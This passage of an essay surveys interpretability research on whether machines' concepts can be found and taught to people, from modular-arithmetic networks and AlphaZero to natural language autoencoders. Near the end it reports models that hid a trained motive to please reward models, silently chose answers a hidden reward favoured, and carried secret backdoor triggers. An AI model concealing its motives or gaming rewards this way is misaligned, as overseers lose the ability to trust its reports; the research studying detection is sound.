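Other researchers soon found that networks don't always learn this method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named it the "clock" and showed that networks can also learn a different algorithm, the "pizza", or several algorithms side by side. The clock isn't specific to one architecture either. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures used the same identities.

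Earlier analyses suggested that a network multiplying modulo 113 needs all the frequencies at once, which made its algorithm look messier and less interpretable. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this apparent mess came from the analysts' choice of mathematical tool. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying numbers means adding exponents: 81 is 3⁴, 7 is 3⁸, and their product is 3¹², which equals 2. When the analysis represents each number by its exponent, the network turns out to use a few clean frequencies again.

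I would be cautious about scaling this up, even though the result isn't weak. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work even though they knew exactly what task the network was performing, and nobody has such a specification for a language model.

### Do different networks arrive at the same concepts?

If unrelated networks learn the same concepts, those concepts may come from the structure of the world rather than from the networks, and people may have learned them too. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that the world's structure makes some summaries of it better than others, and that a wide range of minds will learn those summaries.

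Two agents can make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, one agent's variables must be a function of the other's. A coin with an unknown bias is a simple example. If someone tosses it 10,000 times and splits the record in half, either half is enough to estimate the bias, and once the bias is known, one half gives no more information about the other. Anyone who learns to predict the tosses well will end up with something equivalent to the bias, whatever they call it.

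The theorem assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions. People and AlphaZero don't, because AlphaZero predicts the outcomes of chess games better than people can. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover knowledge that a machine has acquired and people lack, which is the case that matters most here.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) use evidence from real networks to propose that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They listed each picture's nearest neighbours in the vision model's internal space and each caption's nearest neighbours in the language model's. The score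 for each item is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, so seven matches out of ten give a score of 0.7.

Better language models had representations more similar to those of vision models, even though they had learned only from text. Among 78 vision models, the representations of those that did well on many tasks were also more alike than those of the weak ones. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, and because larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. They acknowledge that the similarity is limited because different senses can carry different information, as when touch conveys shape but not colour.

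Gröger, Wen and Brbić found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that some common measures of similarity between networks rise with network size even when the networks' representations are unrelated. Wide networks describe each input with thousands of numbers, and with only about a thousand inputs to compare, unrelated descriptions partly match by chance. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so more layers create more chances for a coincidental match.

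Their remedy is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the pictures, and to compute the score again, many times over. Any similarity that remains is accidental. They take τ, the level that only about 5% of shuffled scores exceed, as the new zero:

calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

If shuffled data often reaches 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes a calibrated score of only 0.2. The best-matching layers were picked in the same way for the real and shuffled data.

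This changed the results for measures that compare the whole arrangement of the data at once. For one of them, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the neighbour lists it stayed near 0.85. Models are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian hypothesis and say it refines the Platonic one rather than refuting it.

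That seems fair, because Huh and colleagues' main experiments used neighbour lists, which survived. The grander interpretation is weakened, since two maps can agree on which towns are neighbours and still disagree about the shape of the country. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds the philosophical objection that similarity between models doesn't by itself justify talk of a single underlying reality. But the question is still open, because *Representing Beauty* (2025) describes work that translated between the internal spaces of different models without any matched examples, which should be difficult if the spaces had only neighbourhoods in common.

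### Agreement that leaves people out

Even if networks converge on the same concepts, people may not share those concepts. Two networks might agree because they learned from similar data or had similar designs. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two systems could independently arrive at the same distinction without any human having a description of it. Huh and colleagues cite studies in which networks' representations resemble activity in the brain, but a broad resemblance can't show whether people share any particular concept.

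Neural networks sometimes agree on something that people miss. If someone makes a slight, carefully chosen change to a photograph of a dog, an image classifier will call it a cat, while people see no difference. The same altered picture often fools other classifiers too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the classifiers are responding to real patterns, though many researchers had treated these mistakes as glitches.

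"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, so it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it remains useful after an opponent has made the most damaging small change to every picture. Ordinary training rewards usefulness regardless of robustness.

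"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" tested whether useful but fragile features exist. It altered each picture in a standard set of small photographs imperceptibly until a classifier assigned it to a different class, chosen at random, and then relabelled the picture with that class. To a person the new collection looks mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats and ships as frogs. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary photographs with correct labels. Nothing a person could see in the training pictures connected them to their labels, so the network must have learned from the invisible alterations. Since it could then recognise real cats, those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats.

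These patterns are probably the clearest case of machine-acquired knowledge that people lack, but they show a limit of human eyesight more than a limit of human concepts. People understand ultraviolet light well even though they can't see it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also argues that some of these patterns are closely connected to features that people do recognise, and may be more interpretable than they look.

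Ilyas and colleagues note that an explanation method that shows people only the patterns they find meaningful will hide others that the classifier relies on. Such an explanation may be easy to follow, but it doesn't faithfully describe how the classifier produced its answer.

### What the dictionaries leave out

For language models, researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which don't require choosing a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions in the space of the language model's internal states. It is trained to rebuild each state by adding together a few entries from the dictionary. A researcher can then look at the texts that activate an entry. If the texts are all about Paris, the entry is a candidate for a concept vector, a direction that corresponds to one concept.

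The state that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds never quite matches the original. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the missing part, which they call dark matter. They could predict about half of this error from the original state with a linear formula, so much of it is systematic rather than random.

The variation that a dictionary fails to account for may include alien concepts, but some of it is missed because of the dictionary's own limits. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), dictionaries built for a single subject area accounted for about 15 to 20% more of the variation than general ones did. A general dictionary evidently leaves out some material that a specialised one can find.

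The usual measure of success can also overstate how much a dictionary captures. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report that in some models up to 99.9% of the variation lies along a single direction. A dictionary that captures this direction can explain 99.96% of the total variation while missing a third of the rest. When they trained a second dictionary on the same model, on average 47 of the 50 entries that had seemed most important had no counterpart, which makes it hard to regard those entries as the model's own concepts. When they handled the dominant direction separately, between 73% and 99.5% of the top entries recurred.

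The unexplained part is an upper limit on what these dictionaries have missed, and nobody knows how much of it consists of concepts people lack.

### Finding what one looks for

Pierucci and colleagues think that the whole record is biased, and that researchers may keep finding human concepts because they have hardly looked for anything else. A probe needs labels, which people supply. Other methods begin with pairs of texts that differ in some quality a researcher has named, such as honesty. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but researchers usually credit it only for the features that people can name afterwards. Tools that turn activations into text are limited to the words people have. Pierucci and colleagues compare the situation to Fermi's question about why nobody has met any aliens in such a large universe.

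The successful probes' findings still hold despite the criticism. AlphaZero's network does carry information about mate threats, regardless of who thought to look for it. But the criticism is right that a list of successful probes can't show that human concepts make up most of what a network uses. To show that, researchers need to measure how much of the network's behaviour their concepts account for. In the addition network, five frequencies account for 95% of the variation in its outputs. No one has come close to explaining that much of a large language model's behaviour.

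Pierucci and colleagues propose separating the identification of a representation from its interpretation. Researchers have identified a representation when they can find it reliably, tell when it is active, and change it with consistent effects on what the model does. They have interpreted it when they can say what it stands for. Researchers can often do both. For example, others have found a direction in language models associated with refusing a request. Removing it makes refusals much rarer, and adding it makes them more common. A good candidate for an alien concept would be a representation that researchers could control equally well, but for which every attempt at naming failed or gave a different answer.

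The proposal is sensible but so far untried. Its hardest part may be the intervention. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that can't move without exposing its own king to check. In such a position, nobody can change whether the queen is open to capture without changing something else on the board. Researchers could change the network's internal numbers instead, but this might put the network in a state that no real position produces, and then its behaviour would mean little.

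A failure to name something may also be temporary. The multiplication network would have been a fair candidate until someone thought of exponents. Researchers who can identify a representation but not interpret it can still watch for it and switch it off. But they know its effects only in the situations they have tried, and to predict its effects in new ones they would need to know what it stands for.

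## Can people learn what a self-taught machine knows?

People might be able to learn a concept that nobody can name. Coaches teach chess largely through puzzles on a theme, and pupils can pick up the theme before they can put it into words. If people can learn a machine's concepts this way, they can use knowledge that researchers have located but can't interpret.

In 1988, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of machine learning, sorted learning systems into three grades. A weak learner predicts better as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as rules that a person can read. An ultra-strong learner teaches those rules to a person, who must then do better than people who have studied only the training data. AlphaZero plays chess at a superhuman level, but it is a weak learner by this standard because it never produces a rule.

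The comparison in the highest grade makes the test demanding because people improve at most tasks just by looking at examples. A machine teacher has to help them improve more than examples alone would.

### Rules that people could apply

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) describes the first documented attempt to meet Michie's highest standard, thirty years after he set it. To measure whether people understand a rule, the researchers used a test modelled on the reading tests that schools give to children. A person studies the rule briefly, then classifies new cases without looking at it again. The average accuracy is the rule's comprehensibility.

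Their first experiment tested how well people read such rules. They gave 78 cognitive science students a family tree and the definitions of four relations, with the relations' names removed. Under one definition, p holds between X and Y if X is a parent of some Z and Z is a parent of Y. Students who recognised this as "grandparent" answered 6.56 of 7 questions correctly on average, while those who gave it a wrong name answered 5.04. For "ancestor", whose definition refers to itself, the averages were 5.75 and 3.08. Many of the wrong names were close to correct, such as "grandfather", so a person can apply a rule fairly well with a slightly wrong idea of what it means.

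The second experiment applied Michie's test. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as a problem in an invented chemistry, and a program called Metagol learned the rule from examples. Participants couldn't work out the relation from the examples alone, but they applied Metagol's rule correctly, so Metagol passed, at least on this problem. However, the participants already had the concept of a grandparent. The rule helped them use a familiar concept in an unfamiliar setting, which is easier than learning a new one.

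Some evidence suggests that people can go beyond the rules they are given. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), novices studied concepts in order of increasing complexity, for example learning to merge two sorted lists before learning to sort a list. The results indicate that they rediscovered "divide and conquer", the method of splitting a list, sorting the parts and merging them. Rediscovering a method is better evidence of understanding than correctly applying a rule one has just read.

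### When a correct explanation does harm

Explanations can also leave people worse off than no explanation. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues taught people the Island Game in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020). The game has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take turns claiming cells, and a player wins with three cells on the same island or three with the same resource. A program learned a winning strategy as a set of rules, which the researchers turned into text and pictures.

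The same strategy can be easy or hard to follow, depending on how the rules express it. Suppose a player wants to set up a win on her next turn. One correct rule is to choose a move after which she can win whatever the opponent replies, but to use it she has to imagine every reply. Another rule uses pairs, meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. She chooses a move that gives her two pairs and leaves her opponent with none. She can count pairs by looking at the board, and the opponent can block only one of hers.

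Ai and colleagues proposed a "cognitive window" that limits both the complexity of the rules and how much a person must keep in mind while carrying them out. People who received explanations inside the window did significantly better than people who taught themselves, while those who received explanations outside it did significantly worse.

The harmful explanations weren't false, but they may have drawn people's attention away from the examples, which would explain why people without an explanation did better. A short explanation can also be unusable, because a short rule, like AlphaGo Zero's training program, can require a long calculation.

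Good explanations also take effort, because an expert has to prepare them for each new subject. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tried explanations written by language models instead. It concluded that these aren't yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a method for choosing what to test next.

### Extracting a concept from AlphaZero

These experiments all had a written rule to explain, but with AlphaZero people can study only its moves, its search and its internal numbers. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to use these to teach people in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for concepts missing from human play, whereas McGrath and colleagues had mostly probed for concepts that players could already name.

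The 2023 preprint *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* began with positions in which AlphaZero had learned something late in training. The researchers generated 1,308 games and kept 3,974 positions in which the finished program and a version 75 Elo points weaker preferred different moves. The weaker version was already very strong, so what the finished program had learned since then was probably advanced.

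They then looked for concept vectors that might explain AlphaZero's preferences:

1. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The researchers chose rejected lines that the program had rated clearly lower or explored less.
2. They fed the positions along each line into the network and recorded the numbers in one layer. Call these z⁺ₜ after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ after t moves of a rejected one.
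3. They searched for a vector v that separates the two lines:

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The product v·z measures how strongly the concept is present in a position. The condition therefore requires the concept to be at least as strong at every step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the entries in v, and keeping it small limits each concept to a few of the layer's numbers, as the penalty on weights did for the probes.

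This is a convex optimisation problem, which means that a solution no small change can improve is also the best solution overall. Standard software can find it reliably. (As printed, the formula has a useless answer, a vector of zeros, so the working version presumably also requires a gap between the two sides.)

One comparison isn't enough to single out a vector. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, with values (2, 5, 1) on the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) on the rejected one. The vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) both separate the two lines, since 5 is greater than 3 and −1 is greater than −4. The preference could be due to more of the second quantity or less of the third, so the researchers added rejected lines that branched off at later moves. Each extra comparison ruled out some of the candidate vectors.

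### Two filters

Many of the vectors this procedure produced represented familiar ideas or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove them.

One filter tested whether each vector could be taught. For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are other positions where the same inequalities hold. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the finished program's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. The student trained to imitate the finished program on some of the prototypes and was tested on the rest. Another student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to check whether any training from a stronger player would help as much.

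In the reported examples, the student learned far more from the prototypes than from the random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it played such positions as well as AlphaZero did after another 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play. This teaching stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

The other filter selected for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and as many from AlphaZero's games through the network. In the nineteenth layer, the human positions varied in 7,857 independent directions and AlphaZero's in 8,269. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set, using the same number of directions from both. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error at every number they tried, which removed another 27.1%. About 17 of every 1,000 original candidates passed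 both filters.

The novelty score is an indirect measure because it compares games by how AlphaZero's network represents them, and a grandmaster may know an idea that seldom appears in grandmasters' games. The players' performance before any teaching is a more direct check of what they already knew.

### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who are named in the preprint's acknowledgements. Each worked at home on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they had two hours to find the best moves. In the second, they spent an hour studying AlphaZero's main lines for the same puzzles. In the third, they had two hours to solve new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases, and never told the players what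 the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave wrong reasoning for it. The published results don't link scores to names:

| Player | Before instruction | After instruction | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
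| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together, the four players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Schut and colleagues report a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which fits a score of 7 out of 16 rather than 7 out of 15. They give no score for the instruction phase, when the players could see the solutions.

The results are weak evidence of learning. All four improved, but if each had been equally likely to improve or decline, this would still happen one time in sixteen. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small, because whole-number changes that fit this record can't produce one much below 0.3. On a cruder test that counts only rises and falls, chance alone would produce a split at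 least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time.

The bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. Grandmasters who spent an hour on random AlphaZero positions might have improved just as much, by getting used to its style or by learning to distrust the natural move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have primed players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to this. They had included a comparison for the student networks by training some on random positions. Doing the same with people would have made the result much more convincing and brought the study closer to Michie's test. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one, but nobody seems to have published a replication yet.

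### A concept or a calculation?

One of the concepts shows what a player might have learned. In an early position, White can develop a bishop to the natural square e3, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first plays it to g5, provoking Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. The pawn move weakens the protection of Black's king, so several moves later White can profitably give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. That sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The player's score on this concept rose from 0 of 4 to 2 of 4.

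*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess, doubts that the players lacked a concept here. Strong players know about provoking weaknesses, and they may reject such a move because they miss something deep in the variations. In that case they lacked calculating power, which an hour of study won't provide. Schut and colleagues agree that the general idea is old, but they see the novelty in how AlphaZero combines known ideas and how readily it sets aside rules of thumb about material and king safety.

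The doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't easily explain the improvement. Players don't get much better at calculating in an hour, so if the gain was real, they must have changed which moves they considered or how they judged them. But they may just have become more willing to consider strange moves in general. Adding positions where the strange move is wrong could test this, because players who had only become more adventurous would play it there too.

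A player who disagrees with AlphaZero's move may still understand the position and play it well. In one endgame, the program forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster objected that Black was running no risk and White could easily have gone wrong, so the move threw away real winning chances against a human. AlphaZero had learned by playing against itself, and its training didn't reward setting problems for a weaker opponent.

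Schut and colleagues found the concepts hard to describe. They write that it may not be clear what the examples of this concept have in common. If the player did learn it, people can learn a machine's concept from examples before anyone can describe it.

### What the filter threw away

According to the preprint's abstract, AlphaZero's extra knowledge is "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment doesn't fully support this claim, because the players saw only concepts that another network had already learned. It can show that some advanced concepts are teachable, but not how common the unteachable ones are.

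The 97.6% figure leaves that question open. Schut and colleagues attribute the figure to their rule for choosing a student, which had to be an earlier version of AlphaZero that mostly disagreed with the finished program. A vector could fail because AlphaZero had known the idea since early in training, or because the vector was noise. Nobody tried to teach the rejected vectors to people.

A network is also an imperfect substitute for a human pupil. The student network shared AlphaZero's architecture and much of its training, so it may have easily learned concepts that a person never could. It may also have failed on concepts that a grandmaster would grasp after a brief explanation. And the search covered only concepts that a single sparse vector can represent. To estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, researchers would have to teach players a random sample of useful concepts,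 including some that networks failed to learn.

### A whole profession

Go offers evidence on a much larger scale. Records of professional games span many decades, and professionals gained access to superhuman programs within a few years.

In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published an analysis of more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the moves the program would have chosen, and rated the human decision higher when the gap was smaller. Decisions became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared. Professionals also played more previously unrecorded moves, and novelty became associated with better decisions.

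The programs are the most likely cause, given the timing, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other changes in how professionals trained. Using a program as the judge also favours players who imitate programs. This matters little in Go, because programs beat all human players and their evaluations are usually accurate.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from understanding and how much from memory. Shin Jin-seo's loss to KataGo suggests that even the best player relies on memory. Every game of Go starts from an empty board, so players can memorize a program's opening moves and reuse them. The rise in novelty doesn't rule out memorization, because a move that is new among humans can still be copied from a program.

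Chess players learned from AlphaZero in a similar way before anyone extracted a vector. In their 2019 book *Game Changer*, Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's games by hand and described its habits, such as advancing the pawns at the edges of the board. Anyone can copy this habit, but a player who understands it also knows when the advance would only weaken her own king.

To distinguish memorisation from more general learning in game records, researchers could look at positions that the players are unlikely to have prepared. If professionals had only memorised sequences, their advantage over earlier generations should mostly disappear in these positions, whereas part of it should remain if they had learned something more general. This would still be indirect evidence of understanding, since a player can absorb a good habit without knowing why it works.

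### From one person to the next

People keep a machine's discovery only if those who learn it pass it on, or if newcomers can learn it from the machine. Levin Brinkmann and colleagues used transmission chains, in which each participant learns from someone earlier in the chain, to study whether people pass on such discoveries.

In an experiment published in 2022, researchers included an algorithm in some chains of people solving a planning task. The people directly after it did better, but the gain quickly disappeared down the chain. Evidently, people could benefit from a good example without learning enough to pass it on. The researchers suggested that human biases stopped people from preserving the algorithm's solutions.

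A later experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, released in 2025, was more encouraging. They argued that a machine's strategy can permanently change human practice if people wouldn't easily find it themselves, can learn it, and gain a clear advantage from it. When a strategy met these conditions, participants passed it on and it survived in the population. The researchers reported that people also understood it.

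These were small artificial tasks, so they show what can happen rather than what usually does. Go seems to meet all three conditions for at least some of the programs' ideas. But Go players don't depend on one another to preserve those ideas, because every new professional can consult the programs directly. The best moves could therefore stay in use for generations even if nobody understood them.

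## Can machines explain what they know in words?

Unlike AlphaZero, which could show the grandmasters only its moves, a language model can be asked what it knows, but its answer may not describe what it did. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When researchers asked how, it gave the method that schools teach: 6 and 9 make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens to get 95. But in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculation inside the network and found that the model used a different method.

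The network uses two paths at once. One estimates the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, which make the answer end in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

A faithful explanation describes the process that produced the answer. The model's account of carrying isn't faithful, although it describes a correct method that a child could learn from. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own method of doing them. If so, its training gave it little reason to make its explanations match its method.

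People also give unfaithful explanations. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. The shoppers said they chose it for its quality, and almost all denied that its position had mattered.

An unfaithful explanation may be good enough for a pupil learning addition, but it is less useful for predicting when the model will make mistakes. If the rough estimate came out at 88 instead of 92, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and the answer would be wrong by exactly ten, an error no one would expect from the model's own explanation.

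A faithful explanation can also be harder to learn from. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other language models represent numbers along a helix. They propose that these models add by a version of the "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues had found in their small network. A child would learn to add more easily by carrying than by this method.

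### A model that teaches

A single answer is a poor way to teach anything difficult. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models should help people understand them through long conversations, an approach they call agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative in working out what the user knows and where she is confused, and uses this to help her better understand how the model works.

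Some researchers imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then introduce a new concept under an invented name, "super_chess_37", and set her puzzles slightly too hard to solve alone. She could ask questions as she worked. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that people learn most from tasks they can manage only with guidance. The grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' study had no such guidance and could only study AlphaZero's main lines.

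So far this is a proposal with hypothetical examples. It will be hard to test, because the user's replies are part of the method and every conversation is different. Kim and colleagues suggest having other language models play the user in some tests, and measuring practical results, such as whether developers find a model's faults faster. Michie's criterion would also be a suitable test, since it requires the pupil to do better than people who have studied only the examples.

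In the addition example, a machine tutor could teach a user carrying, quiz her and correct her mistakes, and still leave her with a false idea of how the model adds. Her good marks would show only that she had learned the lesson. A better quiz would test whether she can predict what the model will do in new cases, including the ones it gets wrong.

Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers might also catch a false lesson by questioning a model while altering its internal numbers and comparing its explanations with what they can see happening. Neurosurgeons similarly talk to patients during brain surgery. Kim and colleagues accept that without such checks, conversation may be the wrong tool for a model that deliberately deceives, because the model can withhold information.

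### Inventing a word

A tutor also needs words for what it teaches. Languages differ in the distinctions they name. Pierucci and colleagues note that Russian speakers must choose between a word for lighter blue and a word for darker blue, while English has one word for both. English speakers can see the difference and could easily learn the words. In 2025 John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued that people and language models need new words, or neologisms, for concepts that only one of them has.

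A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers. Kim and colleagues add an invented word with its own list, then train the model on requests that contain the word, paired with the kind of reply the word should produce. Because training changes only the new word's list and leaves every other weight alone, the word can only call up something the model could already do. One such word, which they call "machine good", stands for the model's own notion of a good answer, which may differ from a person's.

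In a later paper from the same year, Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord trained new words for concepts such as flattery, wrong answers and short replies. The words could control the model's behaviour, and the model could define them. To check a definition, the researchers used it in place of the word in a request and measured whether the model behaved the same way.

This test is sensible because it judges a definition by its effect, but a definition can pass without telling people anything. The researchers found ordinary words that had the same effect on the model as the invented word but seemed unrelated to it. They called these machine-only synonyms. For instance, the word "lack" made the model's answers shorter, which no human reader would guess from the word itself.

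The experiments also mostly used concepts that people had chosen in advance. They show that people can use a new word to convey a concept to a model, and that the model can sometimes describe the concept. Nobody has yet used a new word from a model to teach people a concept they didn't have.

### From numbers to text and back

Both approaches depend on the model's own account. Researchers can instead train a second network to describe the model's internal states. But nobody can check the descriptions directly because, as Anthropic explains, nobody knows what thoughts a state contains.

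Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, get round this by translating the state into text and back again:

1. They take the internal state h of a language model at one token. This is a long list of numbers.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives h and writes a few short paragraphs about it.
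3. Another copy, the reconstructor, receives only these paragraphs and produces a new list of numbers, ĥ.
4. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that brings ĥ closer to h, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

They score the reconstruction by the share of the variation between states that it accounts for, the same measure McGrath and colleagues used for their chess probes.

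If training starts from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser writes nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text from another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which had read many passages and guessed what a language model would be tracking at the end of each. This gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Steps 1 to 4 then raised them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The descriptions have helped researchers find a fault in training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. In one conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found that some questions had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language.

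Another test used a model from an earlier study that had been trained partly on documents about an invented research paper. The paper listed preferences supposedly shared by the systems that score models' answers. Further training had taught the model to cater to these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents that could read the descriptions identified this hidden motive without seeing the training data. Agents using sparse autoencoders did not reliably identify it.

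The best evidence that the descriptions of a model's internal states mean what they appear to mean comes from editing them. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model answered 42 and never mentioned the reward, although the descriptions did. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the descriptions, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's state. The model then gave odd numbers more often. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the descriptions had apparently captured something about why the model was choosing even ones.

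The result is impressive but fragile. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model. A similar edit, which replaced a poem's planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", worked only about half the time.

### False text that scores well

Many statements in these descriptions are false. Given a passage about Korean royal records, the verbaliser may name a chronicle that the passage never mentions. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of the verbaliser's claims about a passage's theme were right, but only 24% of its claims about details were. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for themes, and to trust a claim more if it recurs over several tokens.

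An autoencoder can produce a good reconstruction from largely false text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) investigated this with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers asked Claude for deliberately false descriptions, used them for the initial training, and then trained the autoencoder in the usual way. It scored 0.68 for reconstruction, against 0.70 for a normal one, but only 0.7% of its claims about the passages were plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

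The researchers suggest two reasons. First, a few true words may supply most of the information the reconstructor needs. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when it invented everything else, and an autoencoder that began with only the paragraph about the last token reached 0.67. Second, the errors may be consistent. If the verbaliser names the same wrong king whenever a passage is about a certain dynasty, the reconstructor can learn to infer the dynasty from that king.

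The score measures how much information the reconstructor can recover from the verbaliser's text, though Pierucci and colleagues treat it as a measure of how much survives translation into language. The reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser and may have learned its habits, so a person who takes the text at face value could recover much less, or be misled.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so it is unlikely that the verbaliser's choice of words carries much hidden information. The descriptions could still be false, because paraphrasing and translation preserve errors such as naming the wrong king.

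Training does remove useless text. In another run of the Qwen experiment, every starting description ended with Cato the Elder's demand that Carthage be destroyed. The sentence disappeared within the first 100 or so of 780 training rounds, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training would not remove a false statement for that reason if the statement helped the reconstructor.

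These results come from one small model. The Opus 4.6 autoencoder produces far more true claims but has a lower score, 0.61, which is further evidence that the score doesn't measure truth.

The score also doesn't measure how much of a model's activity is impossible to put into words. At 0.61, the text leaves 39% of the variation unexplained. Some of this may be impossible to express, but some is probably missing because the descriptions are short and the two networks are imperfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention a more worrying case, in which someone has trained a model to misbehave when a secret trigger appears. The model may be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

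### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for something narrower, the words that a model's internal state makes it ready to use. Their tool is the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each number in one list changes when someone slightly alters each number in another. Here the first list is the model's state at its last layer, just before it chooses a token, and the second is its state h at an earlier layer ℓ:

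J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The average covers a thousand texts and includes effects on later tokens as well as the current one. Averaging matters because a pattern might lead to the word "orange" in one text by an accident of context. A pattern that makes "orange" more likely across many texts is a better sign that the model could say the word if asked.

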